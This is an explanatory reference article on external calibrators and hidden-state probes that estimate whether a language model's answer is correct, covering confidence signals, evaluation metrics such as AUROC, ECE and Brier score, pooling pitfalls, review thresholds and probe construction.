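# External calibrators and probes that predict whether a language model's answer is correct

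## What is an external calibrator?

An external calibrator is a classifier that estimates the probability that a language model's answer is correct. It learns from earlier answers graded right or wrong, and does not use what the language model writes about its own confidence. The model whose answers it scores is the target model. Some researchers use "correctness model" or "uncertainty estimator" to mean much the same thing as "external calibrator". Researchers build these classifiers because a language model writes wrong answers as fluently as right ones, and users who cannot check every answer need a way to decide which ones to check.

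In *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration*, Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2020) asked BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot, who was the only British medal winner at the 2010 Winter Olympics. BlenderBot named Michael Phelps, an American swimmer, and added that he grew up in Birmingham, England. The medallist was the skeleton racer Amy Williams. BlenderBot gave no numerical confidence, but suppose a present-day model made the same mistake and, when the user asked how sure it was, wrote 90%.

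That figure is a forecast, and one wrong answer does not refute a forecast of 90%. The figure is calibrated if nine in ten of the answers that the model marks 90% are right, and misleading if only six in ten are. Checking this takes many graded answers, which can also be used to train a second predictor whose estimates may be better than the model's own. BlenderBot got 4.8% of its trivia questions right, so a predictor with access to that record would have started from an estimate near 5%, even when a reply sounded confident.

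### From tokens to a graded answer

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it picks one token using those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again, until it picks a token that marks the end. A setting called temperature controls how the software picks. At zero, it always picks the most likely token; at higher values, running the same question again can produce a different answer. The token probability is the probability the model computed for a particular token at its step.

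Before it produces those probabilities, the model passes the text through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers for each token, called a hidden state. A hidden state carries information about all the text up to its token, so a result from hidden states means little unless the reader knows where in the text they were taken. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) used models with 24 to 36 layers and read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, when the model had processed the whole question but written none of the answer. An early version of their software kept recording after the answer had begun, so information from the answer leaked into measurements meant to cover only the question.

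A model's token probabilities can serve as a measure of its confidence when a single token is the whole answer. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) found that large models are well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. Free text is harder, because a right answer can be phrased in many ways ("Washington", "George Washington, the first US president") and the probability is split among them. Training a model to follow instructions can also make these probabilities less calibrated. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared models before and after this training. For Qwen3 4B, a small open model, the average gap between probability and accuracy on a multiple-choice exam rose from 0.04 to 0.24.

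The remaining ingredient is the correctness label, which marks an answer as right or wrong. A calibrator learns to predict the grader's verdict, which often reflects the grader's mistakes or grading policy. Mielke and colleagues labelled their training answers by checking whether any accepted answer appeared in the reply. Measured against human graders, this matching had a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.91. One question asked for the tool that sharpens a knife, and the dataset accepted only variants of "steel". BlenderBot answered with a whetstone, which two of three human graders also marked wrong. Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Pinocchio*, count refusals and empty replies as incorrect, so a low score from their calibrator may mean a likely refusal rather than a likely error.

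### Four ways to get a confidence figure

The easiest way to get a model's confidence in its answer is to add a line to the prompt asking for it as a number from 0 to 100. The number the model writes is its stated confidence. This method needs no special access and works on every commercial model.

P(True), introduced by Kadavath and colleagues, also questions the model, but it uses the probability of a token instead of the model's written reply. The experimenter gives the model a question and a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false, and records the probability of the token for "true". Kadavath and colleagues found that this probability was poorly calibrated, and typically close to 50%, when the prompt contained no worked examples. Calibration was much better with twenty examples. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant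 that asks for "yes" or "no" and takes the probability of "yes". P(True) requires token probabilities, which many providers of closed models do not return.

Sampling agreement means asking a model the same question several times and measuring how consistent its answers are, instead of asking how confident it is. Ghosh and colleagues drew ten answers to each question at a temperature of 0.8 and measured how far the answers agreed in meaning. On the 842 questions for which they had every signal, agreement had about twice the resolution of stated confidence (resolution measures how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones), but it took roughly ten times as much computation. Agreement can't detect a mistake the model makes consistently, so a model that wrongly answers "Phelps" all ten times gets a perfect score. Hayes and colleagues tried several measures of this kind on answers from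 Llama 3.1 8B and found that they performed near chance on hard benchmark questions, though the same software worked as expected on easy short-answer questions.

Most of the work of using an external calibrator comes at the start, in training. Someone collects questions, runs the target model on them, grades the answers and fits a classifier to the grades. After that, scoring a new answer takes one pass through the classifier, which may be very small. The classifier is a calibrator because it is trained to predict whether an answer is correct. Ghosh and colleagues also trained classifiers on hidden states, but to predict whether the ten samples would disagree, which requires no grades and is different from predicting error.

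### Why stated confidence is a weak default

A calibrator takes more work than asking the model how confident it is, so it has to improve on the model's stated confidence to be worth using. The usual complaint about stated confidence is that it is too high. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026), a preregistered study of eleven models from 2025 and earlier, found that stated confidence averaged 88%, while 79% of answers were correct. The gap depended strongly on difficulty. When the models had to guess a person's age at death to within one year, they stated 34% confidence, but the true probability of being correct was under 10%. On easy science questions, most of the models were underconfident.

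Newer models still have this problem. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. Its probabilities were far too high, although they tended to be higher for the problems it went on to solve. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave several frontier models a chart-reading quiz. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both stated an average confidence of about 98%, but GPT-5.6 Sol was right 97% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84%. The quiz has only 34 underlying questions, but it shows that models can state the same confidence and differ in accuracy.

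Not all models overstate their confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models on 200 private questions and found Claude Opus 4.6 underconfident on all four types of question, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse on four-way choices than a guesser who always states 25%. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that the predictions of post-2025 proprietary models fit their stated confidence better than those of their predecessors, at least under its own prompts. Stated confidence is still too high on average, but the size of the error, and sometimes its sign, varies with the model and the difficulty of the question. A deployer (the firm that builds a product on the model) therefore can't correct it by subtracting a fixed amount.

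Stated confidence can also be a poor way to tell correct answers from wrong ones. Hayes and colleagues studied 1,953 answers from seven models and found that the models stated higher confidence in a correct answer than in a wrong one only 61% of the time, where chance is 50%. This was a hard test, because they chose the benchmarks for being ones that strong models often fail.

A more basic objection is that the figure depends on how one asks for it. Ghosh and colleagues asked five models for their confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, a choice among five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a decision to answer or pass. If all three formats measured one underlying confidence, the questions should rank in a similar order in each, and the researchers set in advance a rank correlation of at least 0.60 as the test. They found 0.13 between numbers and labels, −0.07 between numbers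 and passes, and 0.25 between labels and passes.

The inconsistency is clear in the pass format, where a right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two, and a pass earned nothing. With probability *p* of being right, answering earns *p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 2 points on average, which is positive whenever *p* exceeds two thirds. If a reply of "90" meant a 90% chance of being right, a model that gave 90 or higher should never pass on that question. Of 15,000 numerical replies, 13,121 were 90 or higher, and in 26.8% of those cases the model passed when the format allowed it.

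There are three reasons to discount these results somewhat. All five models belong to the Qwen2.5 family, and the largest has 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The formats differ in their answer scale as well as their wording. Seven eighths of the numbers are 90 or above, which leaves little variation for anything else to correlate with, though that does not explain the low figure for labels against passes.

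Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran a cleaner test that changed only the apparent author of the answer. They showed six open models of up to 70 billion parameters the same question and answer, placing the answer in either the model's own turn of the conversation or the user's. On average, the models were more confident in the answer when it was in their own turn, by 16 points measured by P(True), 18 points as a stated percentage and 27 points on a verbal scale. The increase in the stated percentage ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35 points for Qwen3 30B.

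A deployer who wants to rely on stated confidence must then choose one wording and grade a sample of answers under it to learn how often answers at each confidence level are correct. The deployer can use this same kind of data to train an external calibrator.

### What a calibrator sees

Calibrators differ most in their input, which determines who can run them. In Xiao and colleagues' notation, a calibrator may estimate P(correct | *q*), P(correct | *q*, *r̂*) or P(correct | *q*, *r̂*, *r*), where *q* is the question, *r* is the full response and *r̂* is the bare answer inside it.

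A predictor that uses only the question is called an assessor. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes it as an external model that predicts whether a system will succeed at a task without running that system. An assessor can therefore route a hard question to a stronger model before any answer is generated. However, it gives every answer to a question the same score, so it cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones to the same question.

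A text calibrator that also reads the answer can make that separation. If it sees the full response rather than just a letter or name, it can also use the phrasing and reasoning. It needs only text from the target model, which is why Hayes and colleagues could build theirs for closed commercial models.

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that takes a language model's hidden states as input. The experimenter can record those states at the end of the question (before the model has generated an answer) or after the answer. Both require access to the model's internals. Anyone can get this access for an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, but for a closed model only the provider, the company that trains and serves it, has it.

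| Source of the figure | What it reads | Access to the target model |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The number the model writes | Text |
| P(True) | Probability of "true" or "yes" | Token probabilities |
| Sampling agreement | Several answers to one question | Text, with several runs |
| Assessor | Question | None once trained |
| Text calibrator with the answer | Question and answer | Text |
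| Probe | Hidden states | Internals |

### Origins

These designs come from work published in 2022, though the BlenderBot study first circulated in December 2020. That study trained a calibrator on the chatbot's hidden states for 50,000 trivia questions and used the score to choose between confident and doubtful phrasing. The share of confident answers that were correct rose from 14% to 39%, mainly because the chatbot gave far fewer confident answers. Versions of the calibrator given only the question, or only the text, did about as well as the one with full access. In June 2022, *Training on the Test Set* (Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed, 2022) introduced the assessor and proposed that every deployed AI system should come with one. A month later, Kadavath and colleagues published P(True) and a trained addition to the model that predicts, from the question alone, whether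 the model will answer correctly. They cautioned that this predictor might be learning how hard a question is in general, rather than which questions this particular model can answer.

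## How is a calibrator scored, and what does a good one allow?

A calibrator gives each answer a score between 0 and 1. Researchers test it on graded answers it wasn't trained on. They check whether its scores are calibrated and whether they rank answers well, meaning that right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones. A calibrator can do well on either measure and badly on the other, so most studies report more than one metric.

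### Three metrics on eight answers

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking. Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random. AUROC is the probability that the right one has the higher score, with a tie counting as half:

AUROC = P(*s*(right) > *s*(wrong)) + ½ P(*s*(right) = *s*(wrong))

A perfect ranking gives 1 and random scores give 0.5. Only the order matters, so halving every score leaves AUROC unchanged.

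Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures calibration. The researcher sorts the answers into bins by score, compares the mean score in each bin with the share of its answers that are right, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin *b* by its number of answers *n_b* out of *n*:

ECE = Σ (*n_b* / *n*) × |mean score in *b* − share right in *b*|

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the score *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

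Brier = (1/*n*) Σ (*p* − *y*)²

A lower squared error is better, and a forecaster who always says 0.5 gets 0.25. If a forecaster gives probability *p* to an answer whose true chance of being right is *q*, the expected squared error is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². This is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so a forecaster gains nothing by reporting a higher or lower probability.

Suppose a calibrator scores eight answers. It gives four of them 0.9, and three of those are right. It gives the other four 0.4, and one of those is right. That makes four right answers, four wrong ones and sixteen right–wrong pairs. The right answer scores higher in nine pairs, ties in six and scores lower in one. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (9 + 3)/16 = 0.75. The bin at 0.9 is 75% right and the bin at 0.4 is 25% right. The gap between score and accuracy is 0.15 in both bins, so the ECE is 0.15. The squared errors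 add up to 1.68, which makes the Brier score 1.68/8 = 0.21.

Replacing 0.9 with 0.75 and 0.4 with 0.25 reduces ECE to zero. AUROC stays at 0.75 because the order of the scores has not changed. The Brier score falls by 0.0225, the square of the old 0.15 gap, to 0.1875. The remaining Brier score comes from right and wrong answers that share a score, and relabelling the scores cannot remove it.

### Good calibration with poor ranking, and the reverse

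A calibrator can most easily get an ECE of zero by giving every answer the same score, the model's overall accuracy, but it is then useless for deciding which answers to check. Something close to this happened in the tests of Pinocchio, the text calibrator that Hayes and colleagues trained on answers from seven models. On held-out answers, they compared it with the confidence the target models stated, both as written and after recalibration (fitting a simple map from stated confidence to observed accuracy). The top row of the table shows a constant score equal to overall accuracy, about 53%.

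| Source of the score | AUROC | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant score | 0.5 | 0 | 0.249 |
| Stated confidence as written | 0.610 | 0.299 | 0.326 |
| Stated confidence, recalibrated with a smooth curve | 0.610 | 0.034 | 0.232 |
| Stated confidence, recalibrated with a step function | 0.644 | 0.009 | 0.231 |
| Pinocchio | 0.863 | 0.107 | 0.164 |

Recalibrated stated confidence has clearly the best ECE, but its Brier score is only slightly better than the constant's, because the map pulled most of the scores towards overall accuracy. Pinocchio's probabilities are off by more on average, but they separate right from wrong answers far better, so its Brier score is better. The comparison also slightly favours the recalibrated figures, because Hayes and colleagues fitted both maps on half of the test set, and so on the same mix of questions.

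*Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) reports the opposite case. The probabilities that Microsoft-Decision-1 gave to its chosen answers ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.811, but they were far too high, with an ECE of 0.331. This is easier to fix than poor ranking, because a deployer can correct inflated probabilities using a modest sample of graded answers, while rescaling the scores doesn't improve how they rank answers.

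### What pooling hides

AUROC has its own weakness when a test mixes easy and hard questions. Suppose a product answers equally many questions about history and law, and its model gets 90% of the history questions and 30% of the law questions right. A calibrator could output 0.9 for every history answer and 0.3 for every law answer, based only on the question's subject.

With 100 answers in each subject, there are 120 right answers, 80 wrong ones and 9,600 right–wrong pairs. In 6,300 pairs the right answer is from history and the wrong one from law, so the right one scores higher. In 3,000 pairs both answers come from the same subject and tie, and in the last 300 the wrong answer scores higher. Counting each tie as half, AUROC is (6,300 + 1,500)/9,600, or 0.81. ECE is 0, and the Brier score is the average of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.3 × 0.7, which is 0.15. These are respectable figures, and the ECE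 and Brier score are better than Pinocchio's on its own test. But within either subject every pair ties, so AUROC is 0.5 and the scores can't help a lawyer decide which legal answers to check.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, splits the pooled figure into its parts:

AUROC(pooled) = λ × AUROC(within) + (1 − λ) × AUROC(between)

Here λ is the share of right–wrong pairs that come from the same group, which is 3,000/9,600, or 0.31, in the example. When the groups are single questions, λ is tiny. If each of *n* questions has the same number of answers, λ is at most 1/*n*, so in a test of 1,000 questions at most one pair in 1,000 compares two answers to the same question. If each question has only one answer, λ is zero. When λ is this small, a calibrator can have a high pooled AUROC even if it cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

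*Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) points out that pooling can even rank two calibrators in the wrong order. For example, a second calibrator could have an AUROC of 0.70 within history and 0.70 within law, with the same distribution of scores for right answers in both subjects and the same distribution for wrong answers. Its pooled AUROC would also be 0.70, which is lower than the subject-only calibrator's, even though it ranks answers better within each subject.

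Published results show the same gap. Pinocchio's AUROC is 0.863 when pooled over twenty benchmarks and 0.793 when computed on each benchmark separately and then averaged, with a range from 0.958 on LiveBench to 0.557 on the image questions of Humanity's Last Exam. The per-benchmark accuracies that Hayes and colleagues report imply that a lookup table containing only those accuracies, with no information about individual answers, would have a pooled AUROC of about 0.75 and a Brier score near 0.20. Both scores are better than those of recalibrated stated confidence.

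Hayes and colleagues held difficulty fixed by comparing answers to the same question, using the 397 questions that some of their target models got right and others got wrong. Within a question, Pinocchio ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.726. Part of this could come from differences in strength between the models, because Pinocchio's input includes the name of the model that answered. To test this, they replaced that name with another model's. AUROC over these questions was 0.742 with the true names and 0.705 with the swapped ones, so most of the signal does not depend on the name.

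Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, trained a linear probe on the hidden state just before a reasoning model writes its answer, and sampled ten answers to each question. On Qwen3-14B, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.704 to 0.948 across four sets of factual questions when answers to different questions were pooled, but was 0.650 among answers to the same question. When they used the probe to choose the best of several answers, it did about as well as a majority vote.

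Bulut found little at the start of a model's reasoning that separates right from wrong attempts at the same problem. A rebuilt version of a published probe, applied after four tokens, had an AUROC of 0.849 pooled over mathematics problems but 0.496 within a problem, indistinguishable from chance. A second probe, designed to detect differences between attempts at the same problem, picked up only a small average signal, concentrated in three problems with few failures. On 192,000 answers from DeepSeek-R1, a measure of each problem's difficulty that ignored the attempt reached 0.873. Bulut does not claim that this holds at later positions in the reasoning or in larger models, and later positions do seem to be better. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, studied token certainty, or how strongly a model's next-token probabilities favour a few tokens, in five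 reasoning models. They found information about the question's difficulty early in the response, and weaker information about whether the response was right concentrated near its end.

How much this matters depends on the use. A deployer who handles several subjects and sends doubtful answers to reviewers benefits from knowing that law is harder than history, so the pooled figure is relevant if the test has the same mix of subjects as the product. A deployer with a single subject needs the figure for that subject, and one who wants to pick the best of ten answers to a question needs a figure that compares answers to the same question.

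Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, draw a related distinction between the chance that a given answer is right and the model's expected accuracy on the question, which is the share of right answers over infinitely many attempts. They show that the Brier scores for these two targets differ by the average variance of correctness. If a model solves a problem in 70% of its attempts, a calibrator that always outputs 0.7 has a Brier score of 0.21 against single answers and 0 against expected accuracy. That calibrator is ideal for deciding how many attempts to make, but one that takes the answer as input could do better at deciding whether to trust a particular attempt.

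### Checks on a reported score

The lookup table suggests that any study should include a baseline that uses only the subject, or only the question. Pinocchio's prompt normally names both the benchmark and the model, and removing both names lowers its AUROC from 0.863 to 0.813. A deployer whose users do not label their questions should expect an AUROC closer to 0.813.

Training and test data should be split by question. When seven models answer the same question, their answers often look nearly identical. If some are in the training set and others in the test set, the calibrator can memorize the question instead of evaluating the answer. Hayes and colleagues kept all answers to a question on the same side of the split.

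A calibrator should also be compared with a baseline that uses only answer length, because models often write more when they struggle. On the main Pinocchio test, this baseline scored between 0.566 and 0.570. On Claude Opus 4.6, a model absent from Pinocchio's training, it scored 0.671 and the calibrator scored 0.783, a much smaller margin than on the main test. Xi and colleagues fitted a stronger baseline using reasoning length, stated confidence, number of hesitations and token probabilities. On Qwen3-14B, this baseline scored 0.858 on the trivia questions it was trained for, compared with 0.948 for their probe.

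Even comparing answers to the same question can reward a probe for detecting something other than correctness. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested a probe that reads hidden states before the model has stated an answer, on pairs of one right and one wrong answer to the same question. In the 185 pairs where the model committed to its conclusion earlier in the wrong answer, the probe scored the right answer higher 76% of the time. In the other 52 pairs, it did so 52% of the time, which is about chance. The probe may have been detecting how close the model was to stating an answer.

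The grades also need checking, because a calibrator that learns a grader's mistakes gets credit for them when the same grader grades the test answers. Xi and colleagues used a language model to grade and then checked 700 of its grades by hand. Hayes and colleagues found only 18 doubtful labels among 12,972. But GPT-5-mini graded five of their benchmarks and was also one of the models tested, so a reader would want to know how it graded its own answers.

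The metrics also depend on how many answers and bins they use. AUROC is unstable when errors are rare, and *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* reports it only where a model gave at least five right and five wrong answers. ECE varies with the choice of bins. Xi and colleagues used ten and Hayes and colleagues fifteen, so small differences in ECE between the two studies mean little. Some sources of confidence also don't score every answer. On one of Xi and colleagues' question sets, Qwen3-14B gave no readable confidence in 28% of its answers, and the metrics for stated confidence leave those answers out.

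### From a score to a decision

Suppose that a deployer can either deliver an answer or send it to a human reviewer first. Review costs *r*, and delivering a wrong answer costs *L*. If the reviewer catches and corrects every error, review always costs *r*, while delivery costs (1 − *p*)*L* on average, where *p* is the probability that the answer is right. Delivery is cheaper when (1 − *p*)*L* < *r*, which gives the rule:

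deliver if *p* > 1 − *r*/*L*

The threshold is 0.9 when an error costs ten times as much as a review, and 0.99 when it costs a hundred times as much. If reviewers catch only a share *c* of the errors, the threshold becomes 1 − *r*/(*cL*), where *r* is the cost of a review and *L* is the cost of an error, so worse reviewers justify delivering more answers without review. For example, when an error costs ten times as much as a review and reviewers catch 80% of errors, the threshold falls from 0.9 to 0.875.

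The rule works only if scores are calibrated, at least near the threshold. In the example with eight answers, a deployer with a threshold of 0.8 would deliver everything that scored 0.9, although a quarter of those answers were wrong and should have gone to review. Scores that are too low cause unnecessary reviews. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* applied a threshold of 0.90 to GPT-6 Luna, whose probabilities understated its accuracy on Spanish specialty-training examination questions. The threshold held back 37 answers in the Spanish version of the test, three of them wrong, and 45 in the English version, four of them wrong.

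How many answers get through depends on how well the calibrator ranks them. Coverage is the share of answers that the deployer delivers without review, and risk is the share of delivered answers that are wrong. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, and it also lowers risk if the calibrator tends to rank correct answers above wrong ones. Hayes and colleagues report coverage and risk at several thresholds for a subset of benchmarks on medicine, science and general facts, where the models were right 54.9% of the time. The cost column applies the rule's assumptions to their figures, counting each review as 1 and each delivered error as 10.

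| Policy | Coverage | Risk | Cost per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver everything | 100% | 45.1% | 451 |
| Deliver above 0.5 | 59% | 19.3% | 155 |
| Deliver above 0.7 | 43% | 10.4% | 102 |
| Deliver above 0.9 | 27% | 4.1% | 84 |
| Review everything | 0% | none | 100 |

The rule gives a threshold of 0.9 at these prices. This is the cheapest policy in the table, but it saves only 16% compared with reviewing everything. A threshold of 0.7 costs slightly more than having no calibrator. The subset also mixes benchmarks on which the models did very well with others on which they did very badly. Its pooled AUROC was 0.898, higher than Pinocchio reached on any one of the five benchmarks in the main test, so a clinic with a narrower range of questions should expect worse results.

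On the main test, the deployer could pass between 27% and 35% of answers, depending on the target model, with 90% of those correct. At 95% accuracy, the range was 14% to 21%. The lookup table, which doesn't read the answer, would have passed nothing at either level because none of the twenty benchmarks had an accuracy as high as 90%. At least about two thirds of the answers still need a human to check them, because the models fail about half the time on these benchmarks.

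Coverage is higher when the target model is more accurate, so figures from different tests are weak evidence of which calibrator is better. A fair comparison scores the calibrators on the same answers. Xiao and colleagues trained a text calibrator, the Generalized Correctness Model, on the graded answers of eight models. At a risk of 5%, it allowed 30.0% more coverage than Llama3-70B's own P(True) on the same exam questions, and 10.8% more than a calibrator trained on one model's answers alone. The gain over P(True) is large mainly because P(True) ranked Llama3-70B's answers poorly, with an AUROC of 0.584 against 0.849 for the Generalized Correctness Model.

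### When a user objects

A calibrator usually scores an answer before anyone has reacted to it. If a user then says the answer is wrong, the deployer has new evidence and should update the score. The size of the update should depend on how often users object to wrong answers and how often they object to right ones.

Suppose users object to 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an answer is right after an objection is:

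*p*(after) = 0.1*p* / (0.1*p* + 0.6(1 − *p*))

An objection is six times as likely when the answer is wrong as when it is right, so it divides the odds of being right by six. A score of 0.80 means odds of 4 to 1, which fall to 4 to 6, a probability of 0.40. A score of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1, which fall to 19 to 6, or 0.76. A deployer with a threshold of 0.9 would have delivered the answer that scored 0.95, but after the objection should send it to a reviewer, although it is still probably right. If the user reads the answer and does not object, a probability of 0.80 rises to 0.90.

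The calculation assumes that how often users object to wrong answers doesn't depend on the calibrator's score, and that the same is true for right answers. But a wrong answer that scores 0.95 is probably plausible, and users also miss plausible mistakes. If users object to only 20% of such answers, an objection halves the odds that the answer is right instead of dividing them by six, and the probability falls only from 0.95 to about 0.90. A deployer can check this by grading a sample of answers that drew objections and a sample that did not, then measuring how often users object to right and wrong answers, separately for high and low scores.

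## How does a probe predict correctness from hidden states?

To build a probe, the experimenter asks the target model many questions, grades the answers, and saves the hidden state at a chosen token and layer for each one. The experimenter then trains a classifier to predict the grade from the hidden state and tests it on questions not used in training. The target model stays unchanged. Running the probe takes very little extra computation because the target model already computes the hidden states.

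Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, followed this procedure with six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Most of their questions came from TriviaQA, a public collection of trivia questions. They avoided multiple choice because a lucky guess would be labeled "correct" even though the model didn't know the answer. They also chose question sets that the models often got right and often got wrong, to have plenty of examples of both. They ran the models at temperature zero and saved the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model wrote anything.

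### Fitting the classifier

The simplest classifier compares two averages. The experimenter averages the hidden states for correct answers, does the same for incorrect ones, and subtracts:

*w* = mean(correct) − mean(incorrect)

The vector *w* points from the incorrect average towards the correct one. The score of a new hidden state *h* is its distance along that direction, starting from the midpoint *m* between the two averages:

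score(*h*) = (*h* − *m*) · *w* / |*w*|

Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the average hidden state is (3, 1) for correct answers and (1, −1) for incorrect ones. Then *w* is (2, 2), its length is 2.83, and the midpoint is (2, 0). A new state of (3, 0) differs from the midpoint by (1, 0), so its score is 2/2.83, or 0.71. The correct and incorrect averages score 1.41 and −1.41, so the new state is on the correct side, with a score halfway between those of the midpoint and the correct average.

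Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used this difference of means because they cared more about whether a single direction separates right answers from wrong ones than about getting the best possible predictions. The score isn't a probability, so a deployer would have to recalibrate it before setting a threshold.

The other standard classifier, logistic regression, gives a probability directly:

*p* = sigmoid(*w* · *h* + *b*), where sigmoid(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*))

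Here *w* and *b* are the values that make the observed grades most likely. Suppose right and wrong answers are equally common in the example, and hidden states scatter around each average in a bell curve with a variance of 1 in every direction. The best weights are then (2, 2), the same as the difference of means, and *b* is −4. The probe gives the state (3, 0) a probability of sigmoid(2), or about 0.88, of being correct.

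The methods give different results when the scatter is uneven. If the first number has a variance of 4 and the second a variance of 1, the best weights are (0.5, 2) and *b* is −1. The state (3, 0) now gets a score of 0.62, while the state (2, 1) gets 0.88, because a high value of the noisier number is weaker evidence. The difference of means ignores the scatter and scores both states 0.71.

Logistic regression can fit chance patterns in a small sample, since it has thousands of weights to adjust. Experimenters limit this by penalizing large weights. With few examples, the choice between logistic regression and the difference of means may hardly matter. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) fitted logistic regression and a version of the difference of means to the same 50 questions, and the two methods' accuracy differed by at most 2.1 percentage points on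 every model and task.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues needed 160 graded answers to find a usable direction, and 2,560 to match the result from their full training set of 48,540. Going from 160 to 2,560 cut the random error in the averages to a quarter. These counts are sufficient only if they include enough wrong answers. If a model is right 95% of the time, 160 graded answers include about eight wrong ones, and a deployer who wanted 80 wrong answers would have to grade about 1,600.

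### Choosing the layer

Probes usually work poorly on the early layers. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that AUROC rose through the early layers and levelled off around the middle of the model. The best layer, counting from zero, was 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and 16 of 32 in Mistral 7B, but 76 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. Armstrong and colleagues found the best layer between 56% and 70% of the way through five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Xi and colleagues found a broad plateau at about 60% to 65%, and used layer 24 of 40 in Qwen3-14B. It is therefore reasonable to start searching around two thirds of the way through a model.

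The exact choice of layer often makes little difference. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) reports on probes trained to predict whether Qwen3-4B's first program for a task would pass its tests. Across the last eight of the model's 36 layers, the cross-validated AUROC varied only from 0.873 to 0.878. Llama 3.3 70B was an exception in the study by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues. On simple arithmetic, a probe at layer 76, the best layer for trivia, had an AUROC of 0.835, compared with 0.979 at layer 32.

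Trying many layers and reporting the best test result will overstate how well the probe works. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues set aside 10,000 trivia questions to choose the layer. Di Cicco had only 444 tasks, too few to set many aside, and used nested cross-validation instead. In each of 50 random splits, Di Cicco chose the layer using only the 80% of tasks in the training part, then scored the probe once on the other 20%. The average AUROC was 0.881.

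### Choosing the token

A probe that reads the hidden state at the end of the question has the same uses and limits as an assessor, because it gives its score before there is an answer to judge. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues list the questions that their probe scored highest among those Mistral 7B got wrong. One was about the birth year of A. A. Milne, which the model gave as 1892 instead of 1882 after the probe had already given its score.

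A probe can read a reasoning model's hidden state after the model finishes reasoning and before it answers. Xi and colleagues compared seven positions, from the end of the reasoning to the stated confidence. Only the last token before the answer gave stable results across models, question sets and temperatures, and its results were always close to the best. They fitted a logistic regression to the hidden states at that token, using about 10,000 graded trivia responses from Qwen3-14B. On new trivia questions, the probe's ECE was 0.015, compared with 0.178 for the model's stated confidence.

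This probe's AUROC on trivia was 0.948, well above the 0.734 to 0.826 that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues got by reading hidden states at the end of the question. Some of the gap may come from reading them after the reasoning instead, but the studies also used different target models and classifiers. Reading later doesn't solve the problem of consistent errors either. Xi and colleagues trained another probe for multiple-choice questions and asked each question with the options in four different orders. When Qwen3-14B chose the same wrong answer every time, the probe still gave that answer a score of about 0.67.

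After the answer, the hidden state also carries information about what the model wrote. Armstrong and colleagues read it at this point, but used answers from a dataset instead of the model's own. For each question, they subtracted the average hidden state for the wrong answers from the hidden state for the right answer, then averaged these differences over 50 questions. The subtraction removes anything the question adds equally to every answer's hidden state.

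Armstrong and colleagues also tried subtracting the hidden state for the question alone from the hidden state for the question with its right answer. This gave a more consistent direction from question to question, but a much worse probe. On a four-way science exam, accuracy was 44.4% using Gemma-2-2B's own token probabilities, 66.5% using the direction from wrong to right answers, and 27.6%, barely above chance, using the direction from no answer to right answer. They concluded that this last direction mostly captured the presence of an answer, whether right or wrong.

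The probe performed less well when judging question–answer pairs one at a time, with an AUROC of 0.693 against 0.578 for token probabilities. The wrong answers in these datasets are also distractors that somebody chose. A model's own mistakes may be harder to detect because the model assigned them enough probability to generate them.

### Reading the whole response

A single hidden state may miss evidence from elsewhere in a long response. *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* (Ghasemabadi and Niu, 2025) introduces Gnosis, a network of about 5 million parameters that takes the final layer's hidden state at every token in the response and the model's attention maps. Each attention map is a table of weights showing how much each token draws on each earlier token at one point in the model.

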